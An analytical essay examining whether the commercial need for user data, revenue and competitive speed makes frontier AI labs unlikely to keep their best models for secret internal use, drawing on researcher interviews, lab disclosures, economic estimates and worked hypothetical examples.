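# Do economic returns to broad deployment make secret internal use of frontier AI unlikely?

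## What the question asks

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It can reason, write text and software, and carry out long tasks on a computer. The few companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are called labs. Labs sell access to their models, and their own engineers and researchers use the same models or better ones. This use of a model for a company's own work is called internal deployment. Broad release means making a model available to the general public or to any paying customer.

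Labs routinely use a model internally before they release it, and the dispute is over how long they can keep doing so. One view is that a lab can't keep its best model to itself for long, because it needs users' data to improve the model and customers' money to pay for it. The other is that labs will sell enough to stay in business while using their strongest systems internally, mainly for AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom gave a clear forecast of what labs will do with models that can substantially speed up AI research. Ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer. The interviewers had invited 182 people, some of them because they had published on self-improving AI, so these counts don't come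 from a representative sample of the field.

### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, is a convenient example because Anthropic published dates for several of the stages.

A lab first trains the model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it; in post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves as they want. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the lab's published account of the model's abilities and risks, lists a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text generated by other models) as the training material. Engineers save snapshots of the model during training, so a lab can use an early one while training continues. They also keep variants, such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. At this point,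 only staff can see the model.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal use from development by whether the system is already performing tasks and producing value, though only for the organisation that built it. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before using a model internally, to check that the model would not damage the company's own computer systems. Staff got the first early version on February 24, 2026.

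The internal use that matters most here is automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that produce better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, running the machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, reading the results, deciding what to try next). By May 2026 Claude, the company's family of models, was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. It could also match or beat skilled people at running an experiment that someone else had specified. It was still much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue, so AI research was only partly automated.

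Testing overlaps with internal use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, which looked for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and weapons. So a few outsiders can be familiar with a model before the public has heard of it, but the company chooses them.

On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it a limited release, meaning that only a chosen group of outside partners could use it. These partners maintain important software and were allowed to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic declined to sell it generally, mainly because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A long document about the model was available to the public.

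Broad and limited release can also happen on the same day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers two configurations of one model. Both have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, is limited to vetted people and organisations.

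Outsiders can learn about a broadly released model without the company's permission, because customers complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. Internal use gives outsiders none of these sources, as Kwon and Casper point out, and they learn about it when the company decides to disclose it. California's SB 53 does require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those summaries are confidential, and the act provides no independent way to verify them.

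Definitions of internal deployment differ. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does sensitive work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the lab also sells it. The wider definition is more useful here because a lab keeps using a model internally after release, even though it no longer has exclusive access.

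### What a lab sells, and what it learns from users

Labs earn money in three main ways. Subscribers pay a monthly fee for a chatbot. Developers pay to build a model into their own products through an API, and are charged by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Labs also sell finished products, such as Claude Code. According to Sacra, a developer gives Claude Code a task such as fixing a bug, and the program reads the code, edits files, runs tests and returns the changes for review. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put Claude Code's annualized sales above $2.5 billion as of February 2026. Anthropic's total revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $17 billion.

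A lab can earn this money without selling its strongest model. It can instead sell a smaller, cheaper model trained on the strongest model's outputs, a technique called distillation, which gives the smaller model part of the larger one's ability. One researcher told Field and colleagues that labs would hold back the large model, partly because rivals could distil it too, and that "they will distill it themselves to their cheaper models".

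Sales can also bring in user-interaction data, the records of what users ask, accept, reject, correct or abandon. When a programmer replaces a suggested fix with a different one, the record can contain a problem, a failed answer and a better answer, all of which a lab could train on. But customers can pay for a product without supplying training data. Anthropic (2026) says the training data for its Claude Haiku 5.5 model included user data that came with feedback or bug reports, or that users had explicitly permitted for training.

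Employees who use a model leave the same kind of records. Anthropic tracks how often its own staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it during a task. A model used only internally has far fewer users than a public one, and they bring it a narrower range of problems.

### The argument under test

Written out in steps, the case against long secret use runs as follows.

1. To keep improving its models, a lab needs data from large numbers of users.
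2. To pay for chips, electricity and staff, a lab needs large and growing revenue.
3. A lab gets enough of either only if it releases its best model broadly.
4. Therefore a lab is unlikely to use its best model in secret for long.

Hardly anyone would deny the first two premises outright, but people disagree about the amounts involved. A lab with a hundred million users may gain a great deal from the next million, or almost nothing. It may need revenue to grow every quarter, or it may have enough money in the bank to wait a year.

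The third premise ties data and revenue to the lab's *best* model, while the first two require only that the lab have users and customers for some product. If an older or distilled model brings in nearly as much data and revenue, a person can accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion.

The premises also don't directly support the word "secret" in the conclusion. They concern who can use a model, which is a separate question from whether anyone outside the lab has been told about it. The argument about data and sales bears on secrecy only because a lab cannot sell a model without revealing it.

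Large sales also do not show that a lab is focused on its customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. It interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", that is, having AI systems build their own successors. On this reading, the company also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This is a commentator's reading of a legal filing, and it leaves open whether Anthropic would hold back the models that build the successors. The reading still makes it hard to treat selling widely and working on automated research as alternatives.

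### Three meanings of secret internal use

The phrase "secret internal use" can refer to three situations, and the argument has a different grip on each.

In the mildest form of internal use, the lab uses the model first and releases it to the public later. In another, the lab uses the model internally and retires it without ever releasing it. Pistillo (2025) makes this distinction in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, noting that a company's exclusive use may be temporary or permanent. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of systems to stay internal, possibly for as long as they are in use.

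A third situation is use that outsiders do not know about. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns of labs "developing models in secret and only announcing them upon release". This secrecy can occur in either of the other two situations but does not have to, since a model headed for release may be unknown until launch day and one that will never be sold may be well known. Something close to the second case happened in 2025, when the public knew of an OpenAI model that it could not yet use. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes how OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August while the other model, which had reached gold-medal level at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, was still months from release.

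Three measures distinguish these situations. The first, the *access lag*, is the time from a model's first internal use to its broad release. The second, the *disclosure lag*, is the time from first internal use to the company's public disclosure that the model exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the time between Mythos Preview's internal availability and its public announcement at six weeks or more. This is consistent with Anthropic's dates of February 24 for internal availability and April 7 for the announcement. The announcement ended the disclosure lag, but the access lag continued with no foreseeable end because Anthropic had decided against general release.

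The third measure is the *internal-public gap*, the difference in capability between the best model used inside a company and the best one the public can use. The gap is not necessarily larger when the lags are longer. A lab might keep a model unreleased for a year even though it is barely better than the one it sells, or release a far better one after six weeks.

The gap is also harder to measure than a date because it varies with the task. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same underlying model, and their users may notice no difference when writing ordinary software, but in some areas of biology the safeguards block one user and not the other. Employees can have further advantages. Kwon and Casper mention internal systems that can read a company's private code and launch training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. Charnock and colleagues note that a model given more inference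 compute, the computing power that runs a finished model, can perform far above the level its training alone would suggest. A lab could therefore widen the gap without building a new model, by giving its own copies more inference compute.

The argument can succeed against one meaning of "secret internal use" and fail against another. Suppose a lab called Alder sells a model, Alder 3, to thirty million subscribers. In January its researchers finish Alder 4, tell nobody, and use it to design experiments. In April they distil it into a smaller model and sell that as Alder 3.5. Subscribers prefer it to anything Alder's rivals offer, and they stay. By December, Alder 4 has helped to build Alder 5. The lab announces and releases Alder 5 and switches Alder 4 off.

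Alder had users and revenue all year, so premises 1 and 2 can both be true of it. Yet it used its best model, Alder 4, for eleven months without releasing it or telling anyone. Its subscribers could compare Alder 3.5 only with other companies' products, so they had no reason to leave over the better model Alder was withholding.

Now suppose that in May a rival releases a model as good as Alder 4. Subscribers start to leave, and Alder has to sell something equally good, either Alder 4 itself or a close relative. Competition has limited the internal-public gap, and so how long Alder can hold back that level of ability. The data premise may add to the pressure. Thirty million people have been correcting Alder 3.5's mistakes, and if Alder 4 makes different ones, those corrections may not help much in fixing them. So even in this case, the argument gives some reason to doubt that Alder would delay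 for long.

The argument from economic returns has much less force against secrecy. The rival gives Alder a reason to sell Alder 4 in May, but no reason to have mentioned it in February. Pressure to disclose the model would have to come from investors who want to see what their money has bought, or from staff. Interviewees told Field and colleagues about both leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

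## The case that labs must release widely

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in April 2025, is a conversation between Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Cotra worried that labs might use their AI mainly to speed up AI research and sell just enough to keep going. Narayanan called this a fair concern but thought it unlikely, because "much of the learning has to happen through deployment".

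### What a lab can't learn on its own

Narayanan had worked out the reasoning with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate invention (new methods, such as the large language model) from innovation (products that people and businesses can use) and from diffusion (the spread of those products, which may require firms to reorganise and laws to change). In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the AI code editor as an example of innovation and notes a "big gap between models and products". A lab can invent a method without customers, but Narayanan thinks it needs them to close that gap.

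One reason is that some errors do more harm than others. OpenAI's Deep Research searches the web and writes reports. If it gets a paragraph wrong, the user can delete it, but if a shopping agent gets an order wrong, it has already spent the user's money. Narayanan thinks this explains much of the difference between the agents that worked in 2025 and those that didn't. It also affects how a lab can train them. A program can lose a million board games while it learns without harming anyone, but few people would let an agent book a million wrong flights to learn how to book the right ones. Labs therefore have to do trial and error on real tasks slowly, through products narrow enough that customers will tolerate the mistakes.

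Some invented numbers show why the slow part can last a long time. If booking a trip takes 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it will book only about two trips in three without a mistake. At 99.9% per step it will book about 98 in 100, but the remaining failures are rare, and a lab may not know to fix a failure it never sees. Suppose one odd kind of ticket makes the agent fail once in 10,000 bookings. A lab whose 5,000 employees each book two trips a year would see this failure about once a year, while ten million customers booking at the same rate would see it about 2,000 times.

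Organisations also hold knowledge that they rarely write down, such as which manager really has to approve a purchase, or which supplier's invoices tend to contain mistakes. Engineers can write rules for such cases by hand. Narayanan doesn't think they will always have to, since a model can learn to handle exceptions, but he expects it to learn largely "within real organizations doing real tasks".

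People who run labs describe something similar. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), Collison, the head of Stripe, asked OpenAI's chief executive why several companies' coding models had improved so sharply at about the same time. Altman mentioned raw reasoning ability, enough data, and a "feedback loop of people using it for code", but did not say how much each had contributed. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), by its finance chief Sarah Friar, describes feedback as part of a larger cycle in which wide adoption brings OpenAI revenue, information about where customers run into trouble, and a view of future demand, all of which help it build the next models and data centres. Friar was defending OpenAI's heavy spending, which gives the company a reason to want investors to believe in the cycle, but her account matches Narayanan's on what customers supply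 besides money.

Narayanan also thinks the labs' history supports him. He agrees with Cotra that the labs hoped to get by with minimal products on the way to much more general AI. In his view, they have had to put far more work into products than they wanted. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that they needed the data, since a lab that needed only the money would have done the same.

His argument is about data, and it applies most strongly to a lab that tries to build generally capable AI without ever releasing anything. It gives much less reason to expect a short access lag, because a lab that used a model internally for six months and then released it would still collect the feedback, only later. The argument also doesn't imply openness. Narayanan told Cotra that he would support transparency measures to reveal whether labs were doing what she feared, which would be of little use if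 deployment already kept outsiders informed.

The argument also applies least well to AI research. A lab is itself an organisation doing real tasks. Its engineers fix bugs, run experiments and know its unwritten rules. When an experiment fails, they lose computing time, but no customer loses money. Although the 5,000 employees in the example would teach an agent little about odd tickets, they could teach it a great deal about writing training code.

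Narayanan said he would change his mind if AI skills transferred strongly from games to open-ended tasks, or if someone built a really convincing simulation of such tasks. He would also change it if a lab developed some practical skill almost entirely in-house, such as planning a wedding or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. Another piece of strong evidence against his view would be lab staff deferring to AI across broad areas, with AI systems making procurement decisions and doing the work of team leaders. A disappointing model would not be much support for his view. In a companion guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that readers who were won over by the letdown of GPT-5 might not have understood the thesis.

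Separately, he expects AI to affect the rest of the world gradually, whatever happens inside AI companies, because people and institutions take time to adopt new tools. This is no reason to expect release, since it could be true even if a lab kept a much better model to itself for years.

### Where the economic value lies

A lab that could learn everything it needed in-house might still lose money by not releasing its AI. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue on economic grounds that they expect most of the value to come from automating ordinary work across the whole economy. They disagree with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who have all singled out scientific research as a main way AI will benefit people.

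Erdil and Barnett base their case on American growth from 1988 to 2022. Labour productivity, the amount produced per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year. About half of that came from capital deepening (more and better equipment per worker). Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment don't account for, grew by about 0.8% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 percentage points of this to privately funded research and development (R&D). Erdil and Barnett add about another 0.2 points for public research, using an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens. That brings all R&D to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques explain much of the remainder.

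Spending is similarly concentrated outside R&D. The United States puts about $5 trillion a year into capital investment and $1 trillion into private R&D, and it spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett also compare elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. They put the elasticity for labour at about 0.6, roughly five times that for R&D. They conclude that AI would produce the most value by doing the work on which the economy already spends the most.

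Another of their points matters more for a lab deciding what to do with its own model. Most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the company that paid for it, because others copy or build on the results. A company that sells AI labour, by contrast, collects payment directly. But a lab can reduce these spillovers by keeping its research secret, so the point is weaker for private AI research than for research that ends up in journals and products.

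The main objection to Erdil and Barnett's figures is that they undervalue research. Firms may spend little on R&D because others reap so much of the benefit and because competing teams duplicate one another's work, in which case low spending is weak evidence that R&D is worth little. Erdil and Barnett accept that this is possible, but reply that productivity differs between places and periods for many reasons besides research, so R&D is unlikely to explain most of the variation. They also consider the assumption, made in an influential paper by Bloom and colleagues (2020), that R&D is the source of all growth in total factor productivity. Even then, the elasticity for R&D is about 0.3, half the figure for labour.

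The reply works for the economy as a whole, but it is less convincing for a lab with a limited number of AI workers. An elasticity compares equal *percentage* increases, and a 1% increase in research labour costs much less than a 1% increase in all labour. If the country spends 20 times as much on general labour as on research labour, a batch of AI workers that would enlarge the whole workforce by 1% would enlarge the research workforce by 20%. The batch would raise output by about 0.6% in ordinary jobs, but on Erdil and Barnett's own five-to-one ratio it could eventually raise it by as much as 2.4% in research, before diminishing returns set in. Much of that gain would go to others. Even so, Erdil and Barnett's figures suit a world with plenty of AI workers better than one in which a lab must ration them.

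AI research might be a special case in another way, because it can improve the AI that does it. In a "software-only singularity", AIs doing research find more efficient algorithms, the same chips can then run more of these AIs, and they find further improvements. Erdil and Barnett, who use this term, think this would be about as likely as not if only research effort mattered. They doubt that it is all that matters, because researchers also need chips to run experiments.

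How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that it is 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If it were the same between researchers and computing power, and both mattered equally at the start, then in the standard model unlimited researchers with a fixed stock of chips would get only about five times as much done. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, and they acknowledge that the true value could be 1 or higher, in which case the shortage of chips would not limit output in this way.

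They also expect AI to take over ordinary jobs before it takes over research, because researchers do much more than reason. They judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. An AI that could do the whole job could already do most other jobs. But medical scientists handle tissue samples and toxic materials, while AI researchers mostly write code and run experiments on computers. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. The claim that research will be automated late is therefore weakest for AI research, which is the kind a lab is most likely to automate in private.

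If this economic argument is right, people will see AI at work all over the economy before it transforms science, and there will be no period in which the only powerful AI is inside the labs. But the argument doesn't show that a lab will sell its best model. Erdil and Barnett advise labs to build agents that can browse the internet, operate commercial software and do standard office work. A lab could follow that advice, earn most of its money from such agents, and keep a stronger model for its own researchers. Erdil and Barnett also don't estimate how long a lab might wait before releasing a model, or give a reason for the lab to announce what it is using in the meantime.

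### A few months at the frontier

The downside of delaying release became a political issue in June 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The next day the Chinese lab Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for any company to download and run.

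Two weeks later Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the White House, explained why a delay is so expensive, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Training a frontier model costs an enormous amount, and a lab earns back a significant part of it in the few months after release, while the model is still among the best. Then competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball wrote that "every week of delay" cuts into that period.

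Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train. While it leads the market, it brings in $200 million a week more than it costs to run, and rivals will match it 20 weeks after it is ready for sale. If the lab releases it at once, it earns $4 billion before rivals catch up. If the lab waits six weeks, it earns $2.8 billion, which doesn't cover the cost of training. The lab loses its most profitable weeks because its rivals keep working while it waits.

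This calculation depends on how rivals catch up. If they do it through their own research, a delayed release doesn't change when they catch up, and the lab loses a week of sales for every week it waits. If they do it partly by studying the released model or training on its outputs, they can't start that work until the model is on sale, so much of the income is postponed rather than lost. Ball doesn't distinguish these cases in his passage. The lab also keeps selling its previous model during the delay, so it loses only the difference between what the two models would have earned.

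The cost he describes also begins later than the access lag. Staff can use an early version of a model while it is still in training, but the lab starts losing sales only when the model is ready and not yet released.

Ball also argued that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to almost the whole world. He wrote that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". He was criticising government restrictions, but the same reasoning applies to a lab that chooses a limited release. A hundred partners might pay well for a model, but they are unlikely to use that much computing capacity.

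Ball's argument combines money with competition, and it is the only argument for wide release that clearly predicts short lags. Although he wasn't writing about secrecy, his argument also limits it somewhat, because broad release reveals a model, and the sooner a lab releases it, the less time the lab can keep it secret. The argument sets no such limit for a model the lab never means to sell, but it does imply that the lab must recover the training cost some other way, perhaps by selling a distilled version or using the model to improve later products.

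### Altman's promise

In late July 2026, Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggested that labs with a narrow lead might stop selling access to their best models and use them to build products that competitors could not match. The article conceded that this would probably destroy revenue from selling models to developers, which is awkward for companies preparing to go public. Altman had rejected the idea in an interview that week, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands" and calling the concentration of power through AI "a terrifying thing".

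According to Axios' *Altman plans D.C. push to "democratize" AI economic benefits* (2026), Altman had gone to Washington that month to make the same case and promise to keep AI "democratic" by getting it into as many hands as possible. In *Our principles*, he also credits OpenAI's strategy of iterative deployment, which means releasing models step by step and learning from each release. OpenAI adopted this strategy after hesitating to release the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared the effect on society. Altman now considers that fear misplaced and calls the strategy "one of the most important things we've figured out".

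These are statements of principle, but Altman has described a business that would give OpenAI reason to keep to them. He told Collison he would be happy for the company to have low margins forever, provided it was huge and growing fast. He also said that at a low enough price, demand for intelligence is "effectively uncapped". With low margins, OpenAI would need a lot of sales. Altman expects competition to keep margins down because customers can easily switch suppliers, as many had recently done in moving from a competitor's coding product to OpenAI's.

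As the Alder example showed, even when customers can switch easily, a lab can keep a better model in reserve without losing them, as long as the model it sells is no worse than its rivals'. Any customers who do leave can easily come back once the lab releases the better model, so the damage from a delay may not last.

Altman's statement comes closer than the other arguments to ruling out internal-only models, at least as a policy. But it covers only one company and sets no date for release. A lab can intend to release a model to everyone and still use it only internally for most of a year first. Altman also did not promise to disclose each model when staff began using it.

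The promise also has a condition. On July 9 Altman told CNBC that a company that wants broad access to powerful models has to be confident in its claims about their safety, because otherwise "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". This is a reason to test a model before selling it. But OpenAI could want broad access and still hold back a model whose safety it couldn't vouch for, and wanting broad access would not by itself stop its staff from using that model.

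## The case that labs will keep their best models for themselves

In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra described a lab somewhere "between full secrecy and full deployment". The public knows about the lab and buys its products. But the lab develops AI mainly to speed up research on AI and computer hardware, and it sells only enough to keep going. It might not build a personal assistant, for example, because a good one is hard to build today and would be much easier after a burst of rapid progress.

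This plan works only if the lab can do without most of the practical experience that Narayanan thinks it needs. Cotra suspected that current models lack one or two general skills, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples, and that they might become reliable once they had them. To illustrate what she took to be the labs' hope, she supposed that training an AI to be a lawyer or an engineer might take ten million examples of long real-world tasks, but only 10,000 if the AI had first done ten million practice runs on video games. A lab could plausibly get 10,000 examples from its own staff and contractors, without any customers.

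At least one company has planned to go further than Cotra's lab. Safe Superintelligence announced that it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that it will very likely keep to itself every system it builds along the way. A company that does this has to rely on investors' money.

Cotra's argument is compatible with large sales, because frontier research needs so many chips that "enough to keep going" can be an enormous sum. Her argument depends on which models the lab sells and where it puts its effort.

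### AI researchers are scarce

Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers. A lab whose model could do their job might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. It might then gain far more from using its models than from selling access to them. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, had given 2029 as his median estimate of when AI would fully automate his job.

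By the summer of 2026, AI agents were doing a lot of the work in OpenAI's research organisation. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes the company's figures for mid-August. Agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of inference compute a day, at the prices customers pay. Liberty notes that this doesn't mean research went 3.1 times as fast, and that as agents take over more of the work, something else will probably limit its speed.

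These figures show why a lab wants to use its best model, but not why it would refuse to sell access to it. Researchers and customers can use the same model at the same time, so the lab has to choose between them only if the two uses compete for the same resources.

Customers and a lab's own researchers compete for chips. The Economist's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (April 2026) reported that labs were so short of computing power that Anthropic had limited how much customers could use Claude at certain times of day. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at five times the rate for Opus 4.6, its strongest public model at the time, which suggests that Mythos Preview needed far more hardware. A lab short of computing power can sell a smaller model to many people and reserve the large one, and the computing time it needs, for its researchers.

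The two uses also compete for staff. According to Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, a lab preparing a public release has to build interfaces and filters against misuse, make secure arrangements with cloud companies, and deal with legal questions. It also has to train the model in skills, such as slide design, that its own researchers don't need. This work slows down the people building the next model. Patel adds that as research speeds up, a delay of the same length will mean a wider gap in capability, because the lab makes more progress each month.

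### An edge that shrinks when shared

Some advantages are worth less in total when more people have them. The essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* uses financial trading as its main example.

Suppose an AI reads a company's earnings report and works out that its shares, which trade at $100, are really worth $110. Buying pushes the price up, so traders with the AI pay $101 a share if they buy one million shares in all, $102 if they buy two million, and so on. A firm that has the AI to itself makes the most, $25 million, by buying five million shares at $105.

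Suppose a second firm gets the same AI. The two would earn most by agreeing to buy five million shares between them, but each can gain by buying a little more than its half. In the standard model, each buys about 3.3 million. The price rises to about $106.70, and the firms make about $22 million together, or $11 million each. With ten firms, the combined profit falls to about $8 million.

A lab that sold the AI to both firms could therefore charge them at most $22 million in total, while it could make $25 million by trading on its own. The essay assumes a steeper fall, with total value inversely proportional to the number of holders, so two holders would together have only half as much as one. In the standard model, the total falls slowly at first and approaches that pattern only when there are many holders. The lab could also avoid the loss by selling to a single trading firm, but that would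 be a limited release.

By the essay's estimate, trading firms take in about $200 billion a year, so labs could earn a lot by competing for that money. The evidence that they have started to is weak: rumours that Safe Superintelligence trades internally, labs' work with trading firms, and Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, a company that could help it discover drugs.

A lab has a motive to keep a model for itself where the model's users would compete for the same gains. Most uses of AI don't involve such competition. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records loses nothing when a hospital in another city does the same, and both will pay for it. AI research may be an exception, because a lab with a better model takes customers from the others.

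### Selling what the model makes

Big Technology suggested that labs might sell products instead of their best models. Whether they do depends on how many labs are at the frontier. If one or two are far ahead, they can sell their models at a high markup. If several are about equal, competition pushes down the price of models, and much of the profit goes to whoever builds the best products with them. A lab with a narrow lead will probably end up competing on products anyway, so it has reason to start while its model is still ahead. Big Technology described OpenAI and Anthropic as having such a lead, and suggested that five, six or seven labs might end up at the top.

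Selling a model through other companies has drawbacks too. Cursor, a coding tool, lets customers switch between models from different labs. According to *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, it also collects data on which code changes its users prefer and uses that data to train its own models. This weakens the argument that releasing a model gives the lab useful data, since a company like Cursor may collect the most useful corrections instead. If the lab withholds the model from developers, they can't build tools around it. The April article in The Economist suggested that some customers would then choose the lab's own tools, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

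This keeps the model from the public only if the lab uses it to make something that runs without it. Anyone who pays for a coding tool that runs on the lab's best model is using that model, though with less freedom than a developer would have. Selling the tool also reveals the model and lets the lab collect data from users.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, described that kind of use in a September 2026 post that Liberty quotes. He called OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. His team had become so much more productive that it brought some of its plans forward by six months. But he wrote this after OpenAI had released Astra, so if the advantage was as valuable as he said, OpenAI gave it up anyway.

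### Helping rivals catch up

When a lab sells access to a model, competitors can train their own models on its outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A competitor that already has accounts can therefore start copying a new model almost as soon as it is released.

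In September, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) described distillation as the core of Chinese labs' development strategy. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), states that Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

Distillers are most interested in a model's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers. Xu's (许) *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's defences, gives the company's estimate of how much this reasoning helps. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. A lab can therefore sell a model while withholding its full reasoning, which makes the model less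 useful to copy.

The labs have become much better at stopping distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the data distillers harvested fell by around 90 to 99%. Distillers are paying customers, and Xu reports that Anthropic gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning them away. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had also found people trying to extract its models' reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

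Better defences make releasing a model less risky, which weakens this reason for keeping one internal. The reason still holds to some extent, because distillers can learn from answers and summaries. Blocking them would also delay rivals only for a limited time. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* estimated that the crackdown on distillation and a shortage of chips would delay Chinese labs by months, or a year at most.

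Rivals can also use a released model in their own research. Acharya and Delaney asked why a company would give competitors the same tools that could speed up its own work. Suppose Alder, the invented lab from earlier, is six months ahead of a rival called Birch and builds a model that doubles the speed of research. If Alder alone uses the model for six months, it does twelve months of research at the old pace while Birch does six, and Alder's lead grows from six months of work to twelve. If Alder releases the model immediately and Birch uses it equally well, the lead stays at six months of work, which Birch could now do in three months.

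The example assumes that Birch has nothing similar. If it does, Alder gains less by withholding and also loses Birch's business. Such business can be worth a lot. Liberty cites a report that Meta was spending billions of dollars a year on Claude. A lab might also sell a version that refuses to do frontier AI research, an option Patel raises. Most customers would lose little, and the lab would keep its advantage in that research, where it matters most.

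Stix and colleagues argue that a lead could be worth more than any of these sales if the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work, wins so much that nobody can catch up. They support this "winner takes all" view with the *International AI Safety Report*'s argument that a leader can quickly capture a large market because models cost a lot to train but very little to run. But a lab captures a market by selling, so this argument favors broad release. The case for withholding depends on whether AI-assisted research will extend a lab's lead faster than rivals can close it, which Liberty treats as the key question and leaves open.

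### Reasons for secrecy

A lab with all of these motives could still be open about what it was doing, but Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, argues that the leaders of a lab that built AGI would want to hide it. They would fear that the news would cause a public backlash and make competitors race harder, and they might privately fear that someone would shut the project down. Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability typically existed for about three to nine months before the public heard of it, and predicted that leaders would try to keep AGI secret for longer while it automated their research. An automated project would also need fewer people than earlier secret projects, so fewer people could reveal it.

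Patel expects similar fears to discourage labs from releasing models. If each new model clearly threatened another group of workers, a lab might worry that releasing it would provoke the government or the public in a way that private research would not.

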